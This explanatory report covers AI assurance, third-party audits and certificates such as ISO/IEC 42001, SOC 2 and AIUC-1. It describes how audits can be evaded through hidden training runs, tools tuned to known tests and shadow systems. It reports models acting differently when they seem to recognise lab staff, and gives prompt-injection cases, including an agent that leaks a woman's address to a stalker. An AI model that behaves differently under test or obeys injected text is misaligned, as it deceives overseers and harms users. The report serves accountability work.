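# AI assurance and third-party audit: what they consist of, and what they do for deployment and accountability

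## What assurance, audit and certification are

AI assurance is the work of giving people who did not build an AI system good grounds for relying on claims about it. They might be employers buying hiring software, insurers pricing policies, regulators, or job applicants whom the software scores. Few of them can check the claims themselves, because they lack the data, the skills or the right to inspect the system, so someone else gathers the evidence, judges it and reports the findings. Audits and certificates are the main tools, and the European Union and New York City have written such checks into law.

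The term "assurance" comes from accountancy, according to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), a guide for organisations new to the subject. Accountants still define it most precisely.

### The three-party relationship

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the rules that accountants follow when they examine something other than a company's past accounts. Under its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a responsible party answers for the thing being examined, and a practitioner collects evidence about it and states a conclusion. The conclusion is meant to raise the confidence of the intended users who rely on it, rather than that of the responsible party.

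A vendor might sell an employer a CV-screening tool and claim that the tool recommends men and women for interview at nearly equal rates. In an audit of this claim, the vendor is the responsible party, an outside auditor is the practitioner, and the employer is the user, or relying party. Applicants also have a stake, though most will never see the report.

The *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* (2022), as published by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants (MIA), lists this relationship as one of five elements. The others are a subject matter (how the tool treats applicants), criteria (say, a maximum gap between the two selection rates), evidence (the tool's logs, the auditor's own test runs) and a written report. Without criteria, the auditor can describe the gap but cannot say whether the tool passed. If the criteria call for figures by ethnic group and the vendor leaves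 them out, the IAASB counts the omission as a misstatement, just like a wrong number.

It counts as assurance whether the auditor measures the gap or checks the vendor's own measurement. The IAASB classes advice on how to make the tool fairer as consulting, not assurance.

### The terms, on one example

| Term | Meaning | For the CV-screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A test of what a system can do or tends to do | A tester feeds in matched CVs and records how the scores differ |
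| Audit | A systematic examination against stated claims or criteria, ending in a reported conclusion | An auditor compares the vendor's selection rates with the logs and a stated limit, then reports whether the claim holds |
| Certification | An outside body's formal statement that something meets a named standard | A certifier confirms that the vendor's management of AI meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard |
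| Accreditation | Official recognition that an auditor or certifier is competent and impartial | A national body examines the certifier and never looks at the tool |
| Conformity assessment | Any procedure for showing that requirements are met, by the maker or an outside body | The vendor, or a body it engages, checks the tool against legal requirements before sale |
| Assurance | Well-founded confidence for someone who relies on a claim, through evidence that somebody else gathers and judges | The employer has grounds to believe the vendor's claim about equal rates |

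An evaluation yields a measurement. It might show, for example, that a CV-screening tool scores a CV four points lower when the name at the top is a woman's, but it does not compare that result with a limit or a promise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which covers the companies building the most capable models, makes a similar distinction. It defines evaluation as measuring properties, verification as confirming that a specific claim is true, and an audit as a systematic examination by a qualified party that can draw on both.

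The UK government gives an example similar to the CV one. A company has built its own system for sifting candidates and brings in an outside auditor. The auditor agrees the scope with staff, obtains data and access, and measures which candidates get through. The auditor finds that the model favours people who live in a certain area, which may disadvantage some ethnic or age groups because addresses can correlate with both. The auditor then helps the developers fix the model. Under the accountants' rules, that last step counts as consulting rather than assurance.

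"Certified" can describe people, methods, organisations or products. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study of the assurance trade, uses certification to mean recognition of an individual professional's competence. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) adds certification of an assurance process, such as a provider's method for bias audits. An employer who reads "certified" on the vendor's website learns little without knowing what the certificate covers.

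### Do audit and assurance differ?

Authors disagree about how audit relates to assurance. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, treat audit as one large component of assurance. In their account, an audit examines outcomes, mostly after deployment, to find what is wrong. Assurance also covers the process that produced those outcomes, continues throughout the system's life and is meant to improve the system. For the CV tool, an audit would examine last year's interview lists, while assurance would also cover how the vendor chose its training data and who approved the release, and could begin while the tool was still being designed.

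Kim and colleagues present this as borrowed from business accounting, but it fits the accountants' own rules poorly. MIA explains that an audit of past financial accounts is itself an assurance engagement, one that provides the higher of two levels of confidence. Kim and colleagues also favour a constructive role, working continuously with the developer to reduce risks, which is hard to reconcile with the IAASB's exclusion of consulting. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for much of what their own paper calls assurance.

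Practitioners also disagree about how to use these terms. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals and experts. Several with experience in fields such as financial services said that "audit" has a specific regulatory meaning and should not be used informally, while others found it a useful shorthand when talking to clients. Nearly everyone would accept that an audit is one way to provide assurance. But the label on a report is a poor guide to its contents, and a buyer learns more from its criteria, scope and evidence.

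### First, second and third party

The conventional scheme classifies auditors by their relationship to the product. The maker is the first party, the customer is the second, and a body independent of both is the third. A vendor that tests its own tool is conducting a first-party audit. An employer buying the tool conducts a second-party audit if it tests the tool before signing a contract or hires a consultant to do so.

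"Third-party audited" can describe quite different degrees of independence from the vendor, because definitions of "third party" differ. Vendors commonly hire their own auditors. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, would call such an auditor a third party because it is at least ostensibly independent, though they warn that some people would not call it external. Groves and colleagues would call it a second party because it has a contract with the company it examines. They reserve "third party" for auditors with no such contract. Kim and colleagues ask only that assessors come from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which could literally include another department of the same vendor.

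Internal audit is the kind of audit most likely to mislead a newcomer, because it is independent of a company's management but not of the company. An internal audit department examines the company's governance, risk management and controls, and reports to the board of directors instead of to the managers whose work it checks. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, date the discipline to the 1930s and describe it as standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. If the vendor's internal auditors find that the gap between men and women is wider than the sales brochure claims, they tell the vendor's board, but the employer has no right to be told. Hiring an outside firm to run the department, an option Gomez and colleagues discuss, does not change whom the auditors report to.

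Internal auditors have full access by design, and they can keep looking after an outside team has left. Raji and colleagues accept the value of internal audits and object only to relying on them alone. As an example, they say Google dismissed members of its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models. Those people were researchers, not auditors who reported to the board, so the episode is more relevant to in-house criticism in general than to internal audit.

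### Limited and reasonable assurance

No audit yields certainty, and accountants distinguish two levels of assurance by how much engagement risk remains. Engagement risk is the risk that the practitioner reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially wrong. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and states the conclusion positively, for example, that the selection rates are fairly stated. In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk and states the conclusion negatively, for example, that nothing came to light to suggest the rates are materially wrong. The IAASB still requires limited assurance to increase users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential".

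For the CV tool, limited assurance might mean interviewing the vendor's staff, reading its test report and checking the arithmetic. Reasonable assurance might mean drawing a fresh sample from the logs, rerunning the tool on it and testing whether the logs are complete. An employer who skims both reports could easily think they are equally reassuring. If a practitioner cannot reach the agreed level of assurance, and a qualified conclusion would not be enough, the IAASB's rules require the practitioner to refuse to give a conclusion or, where the law allows, withdraw from the job.

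AI has no settled equivalent of these two grades, though Brundage and colleagues have proposed four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers.

### The chain of institutions

The employer is relying on more than one auditor's diligence. Behind the report stands a chain:

standard-setter → assessor → accreditor → relying party

Standard-setters such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) agree on the criteria. An assessor (an auditor or certifier) applies them to the vendor or the tool. An accreditor, in Britain the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), checks that the assessor is competent and impartial. The relying party then acts on the result, and a regulator may enforce the underlying rules.

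If there is no standard, each assessor uses their own criteria, and two assessors can reach opposite verdicts on the same tool. The UK government says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". A vendor can also look for an assessor whose criteria suit it.

A standard is useful only if a competent assessor applies it. Until then, the employer has only the vendor's word that the system meets it. Assessors can also disagree about how to apply a standard. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food safety inspectors, looking at the same conditions, disagreed 60 per cent of the time on how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made the inspections more accurate and consistent.

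Without an accreditor, buyers cannot tell a careful assessor from a careless one. Britain was roughly in this position in September 2025, when the UK government reported that certificates of competence in AI assurance existed but that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them. UKAS was then running a pilot to accredit certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. This gap is rare in older fields. In the audit schemes that Raji and colleagues surveyed, accreditation was present whenever the audited company chose and paid its own third-party auditor.

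Even if every earlier step of an audit is sound, the audit protects nobody when no one can read its report or act on it. HireVue, a seller of automated interviewing software, made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could see its audit. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups under a civil liberties group's test method, but this did not address legal complaints about how the company had gathered its photographs of faces.

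### Where algorithm audits came from

The first audits of deployed algorithms developed outside this chain, and were often done by people whom no company had invited. Their method owes much to social science. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces it to civic groups that documented racial discrimination in the 1940s and 1950s, to large housing tests in the 1970s, and then to studies that sent employers invented CVs differing in the race or sex they signalled. Researchers applied the approach to software by feeding in controlled inputs and recording the outputs, sometimes with programs that posed as users. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) found 62 such studies of public-facing systems, 29 of them mainly about distortion, such as skewed search results, and 21 about discrimination. Some had large effects. The US standards institute NIST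 had tested facial recognition for years, but measured demographic differences only after *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, exposed them in commercial products. NIST found some groups up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. Yet these studies had no agreed criteria, and companies could dispute how the tests were run. When the American Civil Liberties Union, using the default confidence threshold of 80 per cent, showed Amazon's face recognition product matching 28 members of Congress to police mugshots, Amazon replied that the threshold should have been set at 99 per cent.

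In 2022 Raji and colleagues proposed turning this scattered work into a system. They compared thirteen audit schemes, from organic labelling to nursing-home inspection, and drew on research into what makes such schemes work. They recommended an oversight board for AI auditors, modelled on the body that supervises auditors of US public companies, and training and accreditation open to journalists, law firms and public interest groups as well as academics. They also recommended a national incident reporting system to help auditors choose targets, and a register of summaries of audit results. Two of their cautionary examples were audits of hiring software. Pymetrics, a vendor, helped frame the questions its own auditors asked, and HireVue's auditor reviewed the documentation for a single assessment without independently testing the data or models. Most of the supporting evidence came from other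 industries, and Raji and colleagues concede that it is selective and that the parts of their system may work only in combination. For example, access may help only if the auditor is also independent. They still judged lack of access to data and systems to be the most serious weakness in AI auditing at the time.

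## What an auditor must see, and how sure an audit can be

How sure an auditor can be depends largely on what the company lets the auditor see. Suppose the employer buying the CV-screening tool receives two audit reports, and both conclude that the tool treats men and women alike. One auditor ran a batch of invented CVs through the tool and compared the scores. The other also examined the model's internals, the past hiring decisions in its training data, and the emails in which staff approved its release. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues for the deeper kind of audit, and later authors have built on its argument. The paper adds that nobody can interpret an audit result properly without knowing what access and methods the auditor had.

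### Access to the system

With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs to the system and sees only the outputs. This is enough to run standard tests, try attacks by hand and search automatically for inputs that cause failures. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least this level of access. Black-box access provides concrete evidence about the audited system itself, works whatever the system's design, and carries fewer risks than deeper access.

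The main weakness of black-box testing is that a language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so testers have to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues describe black-box tests as unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour). The auditor also can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it, which matters if someone could remove the filter. A vendor that knows the auditor's test CVs could adjust its hiring tool to score those fairly and leave the underlying bias in place. In 2021, while lobbying on the European Union's draft AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to check performance than access to source code, such as input-output testing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

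Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each candidate for its next word. An auditor can use this to find cases where the model refused a dangerous request but was almost as likely to give the harmful answer. The auditor can then reword the request until the harmful answer becomes more likely than the refusal. But the company decides how much the auditor can see, and the auditor may still be unable to trace how the model reached an answer.

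White-box access lets an auditor inspect the whole model, including its weights (the numbers set in training) and its activations (the values it computes while handling an input). The auditor can also calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. Gradients help the auditor search for inputs that cause failures instead of trying prompts blindly. Interpretability tools, which analyse a network's inner workings, give evidence of what the model has learned. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, can reveal dormant dangerous abilities that a thief or customer might later bring out the same way. White-box access doesn't show who approved the release or how customers use the product.

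Casper and colleagues base their argument on the access each technique requires. They did not run the same audit at several levels of access and count what each version missed, so the size of the gain from deeper access is uncertain.

The labels also vary. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the London defence think tank RUSI, counts training data and design documents as part of white-box access, and some fine-tuning as grey-box. Casper and colleagues put data and documents in a separate category, "outside-the-box", and reserve fine-tuning for white-box access or something very close to it. A buyer should therefore ask for a list of what the auditor saw. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators of frontier models had only black-box access at the end of 2025.

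### Records and people

Design documents, descriptions of training data and internal test results help an auditor explain a fault and choose better tests. With the CV tool, an auditor might use them to connect a skewed score to a decade of skewed hiring. Frontier developers may also write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. An auditor can check its logic without access to the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading developers, lists flaws that reviewers commonly find, such as circular arguments and treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence. It also acknowledges that documents describe the intended design and may not match what the company runs.

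Decision records, such as release checklists, board minutes and escalation threads, show whether a company followed its own rules. An auditor might learn from them that a manager waived a failed test the night before a launch, but not what people agreed in unrecorded conversations.

Logs record what a system did and how the company used its computing power. An auditor can compare them with the documents to check, for example, whether a filter that the policy requires was switched on. But a sample of logs may miss the week when something went wrong. An auditor who cannot verify that the logs are complete also cannot rule out that someone deleted part of them.

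Interviews show how people make decisions in practice. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, *Scientific American*, September 2026) quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He thinks an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none, and needs "access to people, primarily". But people may keep quiet. Boeing employees certified parts of the 737 MAX on behalf of the US aviation regulator, and Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys in which 39 per cent perceived undue pressure from management and 29 per cent feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. This is one reason to give auditors a protected whistleblowing channel as well as interviews.

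Companies may also refuse to hand over evidence. If a company does so without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

### What a clean three-week test leaves open

Suppose an outside firm spends three weeks testing a company's main chatbot through its API, the interface other software uses to reach it. The testers try to get help with cyberattacks and fail. They can fairly report that, in those three weeks and with those methods, they found no sign that this version reliably helps with new kinds of attack. The company then announces that independent auditors have confirmed its AI is safe.

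Even the claim about the one chatbot is too strong, because more skilled testers, or testers allowed to fine-tune the model, might have succeeded. The claim about the company is less well supported. Brundage and colleagues use "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion drawn from treating a part as the whole, and they describe four kinds.

Testing one model does not show that a company's other models are safe. The company's engineers may be using a stronger, unreleased model that can run commands on its servers, and the testers may not know it exists. Brundage and colleagues call this portfolio blindness.

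Past test results don't establish that a chatbot is safe today, because its settings may have changed since the test, which is called configuration drift. If the testers tried the chatbot with web browsing off, and a week later the company turned browsing on and relaxed a filter, the risk is different even though the weights are the same.

A product may be dangerous even if the model in it behaves well alone, because parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Hurel and colleagues describe a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2025. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot, which could read both the email and the user's internal files, would follow them and leak private data. Reading email and searching files for their owner are each harmless, but combined with a way to send data out, they made the leak possible.

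The test also doesn't show whether someone could steal the model. A company can guard its public product well and its research systems badly, which is a boundary mismatch in security. In 2025 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing secrets about the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains its models. Testing a chatbot would not have exposed that weakness. A thief who took the weights could also run the model without the filters that the testers examined.

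The testers also have no grounds to say that the company has no undisclosed training runs, or that it followed its own release policy, since they saw no decision records. Brundage and colleagues say such errors are not rare, though they don't count the audits that made them. They argue instead from how AI companies work, and each gap is easy to see once pointed out.

### Four levels of assurance

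In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make such limits visible. Each level includes the access provided by the levels below it. "Red-teaming" means attacking a system to find its flaws.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Usually a few weeks | Months, at least | Ongoing, over several years | Continuous |
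| Access to systems | API access to several versions, the model's written reasoning, control over safety filters | Grey-box access, samples of logs, computing records, versions without safeguards | White-box access to all models, detailed logs, continuous monitoring | Tamper-evident logs everywhere; inspection of training data, weights and deployment settings |
| Access to the organisation | Organisation chart, signed statements, key staff | Safety cases, decision records, past incidents, staff across departments | Any process, decision or relevant person; internal messages about safety | Full access for several separate audit teams; short-notice visits |
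| Methods | Private test suites, limited red-teaming, document review | Rerunning some of the company's tests, targeted red-teaming, comparing policy with practice | Automated detection of changed behaviour and undisclosed training; review of major decisions as they happen | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections, whistleblower rewards, attacks on the verification tools themselves |
| Example conclusion | Three weeks of API testing produced no evidence of reliable help with new cyberattacks | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests, and staff followed the release procedure this time | The auditor can see all major training runs, and none above the agreed size went undisclosed | The company kept to an agreed computing limit, even allowing for attempts to cheat |
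| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Negligence, cherry-picked results, basic security failures | Most concealment, major undisclosed training runs, changes that undo earlier findings | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs and shadow systems |
| Cannot detect | Abilities that need skilled prompting; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several colluding parties | Wholly new evasion methods; compromised hardware supply chains; unknown flaws in cryptography |
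| Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | Achievable now | Early to mid-2026 | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 with prompt investment | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 with prompt investment |

At each higher level, the auditor takes less on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor mostly accepts the company's word. At AAL-2, they gather direct evidence but assume that the sampled areas are typical and that nobody is actively lying. At AAL-3, they assume that the monitoring works and that at least one member of the audit consortium is honest and competent. At AAL-4, they plan for a company determined to cheat, as arms inspectors do. Brundage and colleagues equate AAL-2 with what accountants call reasonable assurance. They admit that some professions would not call an AAL-1 engagement an audit, though they count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first examples.

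They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The cost rises with each level, and they leave open who should need the top two. AAL-4 could be used to check compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

The hardest part of AAL-3 and AAL-4 is showing that nothing important is missing from the evidence. An employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and the official records would not show it. Compute accounting is a partial remedy. If auditors know how many chips a company has and can account for most of their working hours, the unexplained hours limit how large a hidden training run could have been. Rewards for whistleblowers are a cheaper remedy. A company might also use zero-knowledge proofs, which cryptographically prove a statement about a system without revealing anything else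 about it, but these are still too slow to be practical at scale.

The readiness dates depended on investment, and the one for AAL-2 has slipped. AAL-2 required standard audit methods and agreed ways of protecting trade secrets. In May 2026 Hurel and colleagues reported that there was still no shared international standard for giving outsiders access and that access decisions remained ad hoc. In September Krywko reported that there was no standard for a rigorous audit either. An individual audit may have reached AAL-2 anyway, but such audits are not yet a routine service. AAL-3, which Brundage and colleagues thought possible in early 2027, also looks unlikely to arrive on time. The most relevant development is a 12 September proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to place outside evaluators inside frontier companies. At Anthropic they would have access comparable to that of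 its own risk teams. This would provide much of the access that AAL-3 requires, but not the automated monitoring.

### Why results expire

Developers can change an AI system overnight, so an accurate audit report can become misleading within days or weeks. If the CV vendor retrains its tool every month, a bias audit from March describes a version that nobody uses in June, even though the certificate on the vendor's website looks the same.

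Brundage and colleagues propose timing checks according to how fast the thing being checked changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A training run, release or serious incident would trigger its own review. Software would monitor the fastest-changing parts, such as filter settings and API behaviour, and alert the auditor when they differed from the version that passed.

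A certificate would then list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system. It would lapse on a fixed date, or the certifier would flag or downgrade it as soon as one of those conditions changed. Similarly, an aviation organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to amend its approval.

It is hard to decide which changes should suspend a certificate. Accountants have thresholds for when an error is large enough to matter, but AI auditors have not agreed on an equivalent. If every small update suspended the certificate, companies would spend their time on re-certification and buyers would learn to ignore suspensions. A loose rule would let minor changes add up to a different product that was still certified. The auditor also has to learn of the changes. Companies could announce them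 in advance, but then the auditor would be trusting the company again. Some researchers are trying to detect altered weights from outside by "fingerprinting" a model's answers. They do not yet know how reliable that is, and there has been little work on detecting other changes, such as a new system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model).

### Trade secrets and security

Developers object that deep access exposes their most valuable property to more people. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the information they need, with protection for training data and weights, and to prove that they can protect confidential information before they receive it. It adds that assessors may be unable to replicate a company's tests exactly where the methods are confidential.

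The worry has some basis. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to rate the dangers of each kind of access. They judged the ability to alter a model's internals the most dangerous, because an intruder could plant a backdoor or remove safeguards. They rated plain querying among the least dangerous, though a competitor can still train a copy on a model's answers. The ratings are expert judgements, some of the threats are hypothetical, and many of the examples did not involve auditors. Google supported the project.

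Most proposals let auditors use the sensitive material without taking it away. Hurel and colleagues list controls such as secure enclaves (sealed areas of a processor that protect data even while it is in use), environments that block any export, session logs, and passwords that expire when the audit ends. Casper and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in which auditors can run any analysis on a model but cannot copy its weights. Brundage and colleagues borrow the clean room and the clean team from company mergers. A clean room is an isolated space for studying confidential material, and a clean team is a group of people who may see that material but take no part in decisions where it would give them an unfair advantage. A company can also divide its secrets among several auditors, but a lead auditor must then combine the findings, or the division will produce abstraction errors.

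A secure environment should protect the auditor too. If the developer can watch the tests, it can train its next model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that hides the model from the auditor and the tests from the developer, but only on small models outside commercial use.

Even an auditor with secure access may not be free to publish everything it finds. Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could redact material that is proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that reserving any right to redact means "you've already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too sweeping, since a full account of how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, expects redaction to be a political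 and commercial question. It would be sounder for someone other than the company to decide on disputed cuts, and Brundage and colleagues propose arbitration. Chiodo and Edwards also think that auditors who work alongside a company's staff will grow too friendly to criticise it, which complicates Chiodo's view that auditors mainly need access to people.

### What the tests cannot yet measure

Even with full access, auditors would have imperfect tests. Some measure the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum asks whether hacking competitions test real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving, and whether questions about pathogens test the ability to build a weapon or just knowledge of microbiology. Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change the results, and the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Red-teaming results depend heavily on who is attacking, and the most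 dangerous attack may emerge only after release, when far more people are trying.

A newer problem is that models respond differently depending on who seems to be asking. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but when the user seemed to work at an AI lab, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer and more critically. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this recognition is no longer visible in newer models.

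This weakens one of the main arguments for black-box testing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes the results of such testing as "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice. That may be nearly true of a simple CV scorer if the vendor cannot recognise the test CVs, but it is not safe to assume of a model that adjusts its behaviour to its audience. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought there were at least a few months before AI systems could scheme well enough to undermine an audit. Those months have passed. The Transluce results do not show scheming, but auditors still lack a reliable way to tell whether a model is behaving normally under test.

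Auditors disagree about how to test a model that may recognise when it is being tested. Chiodo wants to sample a model's behaviour when it does not think anyone is looking. Steinhardt doubts that having people review random samples of ordinary use would be enough, because such reviews do not reveal new problems before they happen. White-box access might help, if a model's activations showed that it had recognised a tester even when its written reasoning did not. Steinhardt says, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

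There are also too few people to do the work. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team, because nobody else can properly audit that role's work. Few audit organisations could assemble such a team, and Brundage and colleagues expect lead auditors to rely on subcontractors for some time.

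## What a certificate certifies

Buyers rarely read a full audit report. They are more likely to see a certificate, and AI vendors may display several that cover very different things, so passing one doesn't mean a company would pass the others. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages its AI. A SOC 2 report, which vendors often call a certificate, covers a set of controls over a company's systems and data. An AIUC-1 certificate covers how a particular AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as answering questions) behaved under test.

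Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer customers, look up orders and issue refunds. A man trying to find his former partner opens a chat and gives her name. He pastes in text that looks like a note from support staff saying they have already confirmed his identity. The agent gives him her new address. This is a prompt injection, an attack in which an outsider's text gets a model to follow instructions it should ignore.

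| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | SOC 2 report | AIUC-1 certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The organisation's management of AI | Controls over a system and its data | A named agent's behaviour, and the controls around it |
| Assessor | A certification body | A licensed accountant | An auditor whom the standard's owner accredits |
| Repeat checks | Yearly visits, full renewal every three years | A new report, normally every year | Technical tests at least every quarter |
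| Would it reveal the shop's problem? | Only if the shop's own records did | Only if the shop had listed a control against such attacks | Probably, if the testers tried a similar attack |

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the management process

A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines that an organisation uses to set goals and check that it is meeting them. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for such a system for AI. A company must decide which of its AI activities the system covers, write a policy, put people in charge, and assess both the risks and the possible effects on individuals and society. It must then audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct any problems. An annex lists 38 controls, on matters such as data quality and what to tell users, and the company can leave some out if it explains why.

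The certification audit has two stages. Auditors first read the documents and judge whether the company is ready, then interview staff and sample records to see whether people do what the documents describe. The company must deal with any serious gap before it gets a certificate, which lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a smaller surveillance audit that concentrates on the company's internal audits, complaints, recent changes and earlier faults. It does a full recertification audit before the certificate expires.

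At the shop, the auditors might find prompt injection listed in the risk register, with a manager responsible for it, a schedule of tests and minutes of a meeting about the results, and the shop would pass. The auditors would not normally attack the agent themselves, so if the shop's tests were too easy, the auditors would see an orderly process and good results. They might still discover the problem, for example if the records showed that staff had reported a leak and nobody had acted.

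ISO's general rules for certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1, reflect this limit. A certified company may not put the certification mark on a product or its packaging, or use it in any other way that suggests the product itself conforms. A badge inside the shop's chat window would probably break that rule. European standards bodies also chose to write a separate quality-management standard for the EU's AI Act instead of relying on ISO/IEC 42001.

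ISO/IEC 42006:2025 adds rules for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. It covers what their auditors must know about AI and how to calculate the time an audit needs. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) treats the standard's impartiality requirements as rules about who controls the auditor. Certifiers started work before these rules existed. ANAB, a US accreditation body, granted its first ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that sells such audits. Certificates last three years, so some that are still valid probably predate the AI-specific rules. The new rules should make auditors better qualified, but auditors still examine the management process and not the agent.

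### SOC 2 and the controls

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US accountants' professional body, introduced System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports in 2011 for customers of companies such as cloud providers and payroll processors. Only a licensed certified public accountant (CPA) may sign one. A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion. In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (April 2026), AICPA vice-president Amy Pawlicki stressed that SOC 2 is "not a certification" and said it gives the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements.

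Pawlicki's distinction matters because SOC 2 reports differ in scope. A report can cover any or all of five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A vendor's badge might therefore stand for an examination of all five or of security alone. A buyer has to read the report to find out, and the general public usually can't, because SOC 2 reports are restricted to parties who know enough about the system and the service. The Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* (2025) explains that a SOC 3 report covers the same subjects for general readers.

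SOC 2 reports also come in two types. In a Type I report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls are suitably designed as of a particular date. In a Type II report, the accountant also gives an opinion on whether the controls worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months. Suppose the shop has a rule that people who leave the company lose access to customer records within a day. For Type I, the accountant examines the rule and how the shop has set it up. For Type II, the accountant also checks when accounts were closed for a sample of people who left during the period.

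Even a Type II report could miss the leaked address. The shop's controls keep unauthorised people out of the customer database, but the agent is authorised to use it. The agent looked up the address through a valid account, over an encrypted connection, and the system logged the request. Every listed control worked, so the accountant could issue a clean report covering the day of the leak.

The shop could add a control against prompt injection, and the accountant would then test it. But the current SOC 2 criteria apply to information systems in general and have no section on AI. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* describes a joint report by the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart that lists a broader lack of suitable criteria as one of the main obstacles to AI assurance.

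In October 2026 the AICPA proposed a revision to its SOC 2 criteria. It would add points on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, poisoned data, training data and automated decisions, among other subjects (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Comments close on 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the new criteria, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although firms may adopt them earlier. In November the AICPA also opened a consultation on the criteria for describing a company's system in a SOC 2 report (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

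The AI additions may be less binding than they sound. Umesh describes them as "points of focus", which are considerations that help a company and its auditor apply a broader criterion. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* summarises the AICPA's existing guidance, under which a company's controls need not address every point. The AICPA took the same approach in 2022, when it updated the points of focus on technological threats without changing the criteria (EY, 2022). The new draft would give the shop's accountant a clear prompt to ask about manipulation of the agent. The shop might still pass without a specific control against it if the accountant judged that the broader security criterion was met.

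### AIUC-1 and measured behaviour

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies, audits and insures AI agents, created AIUC-1. The standard has six principles: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact. As in the other two schemes, assessors check governance and controls, but for AIUC-1 they also try to make the agent misbehave.

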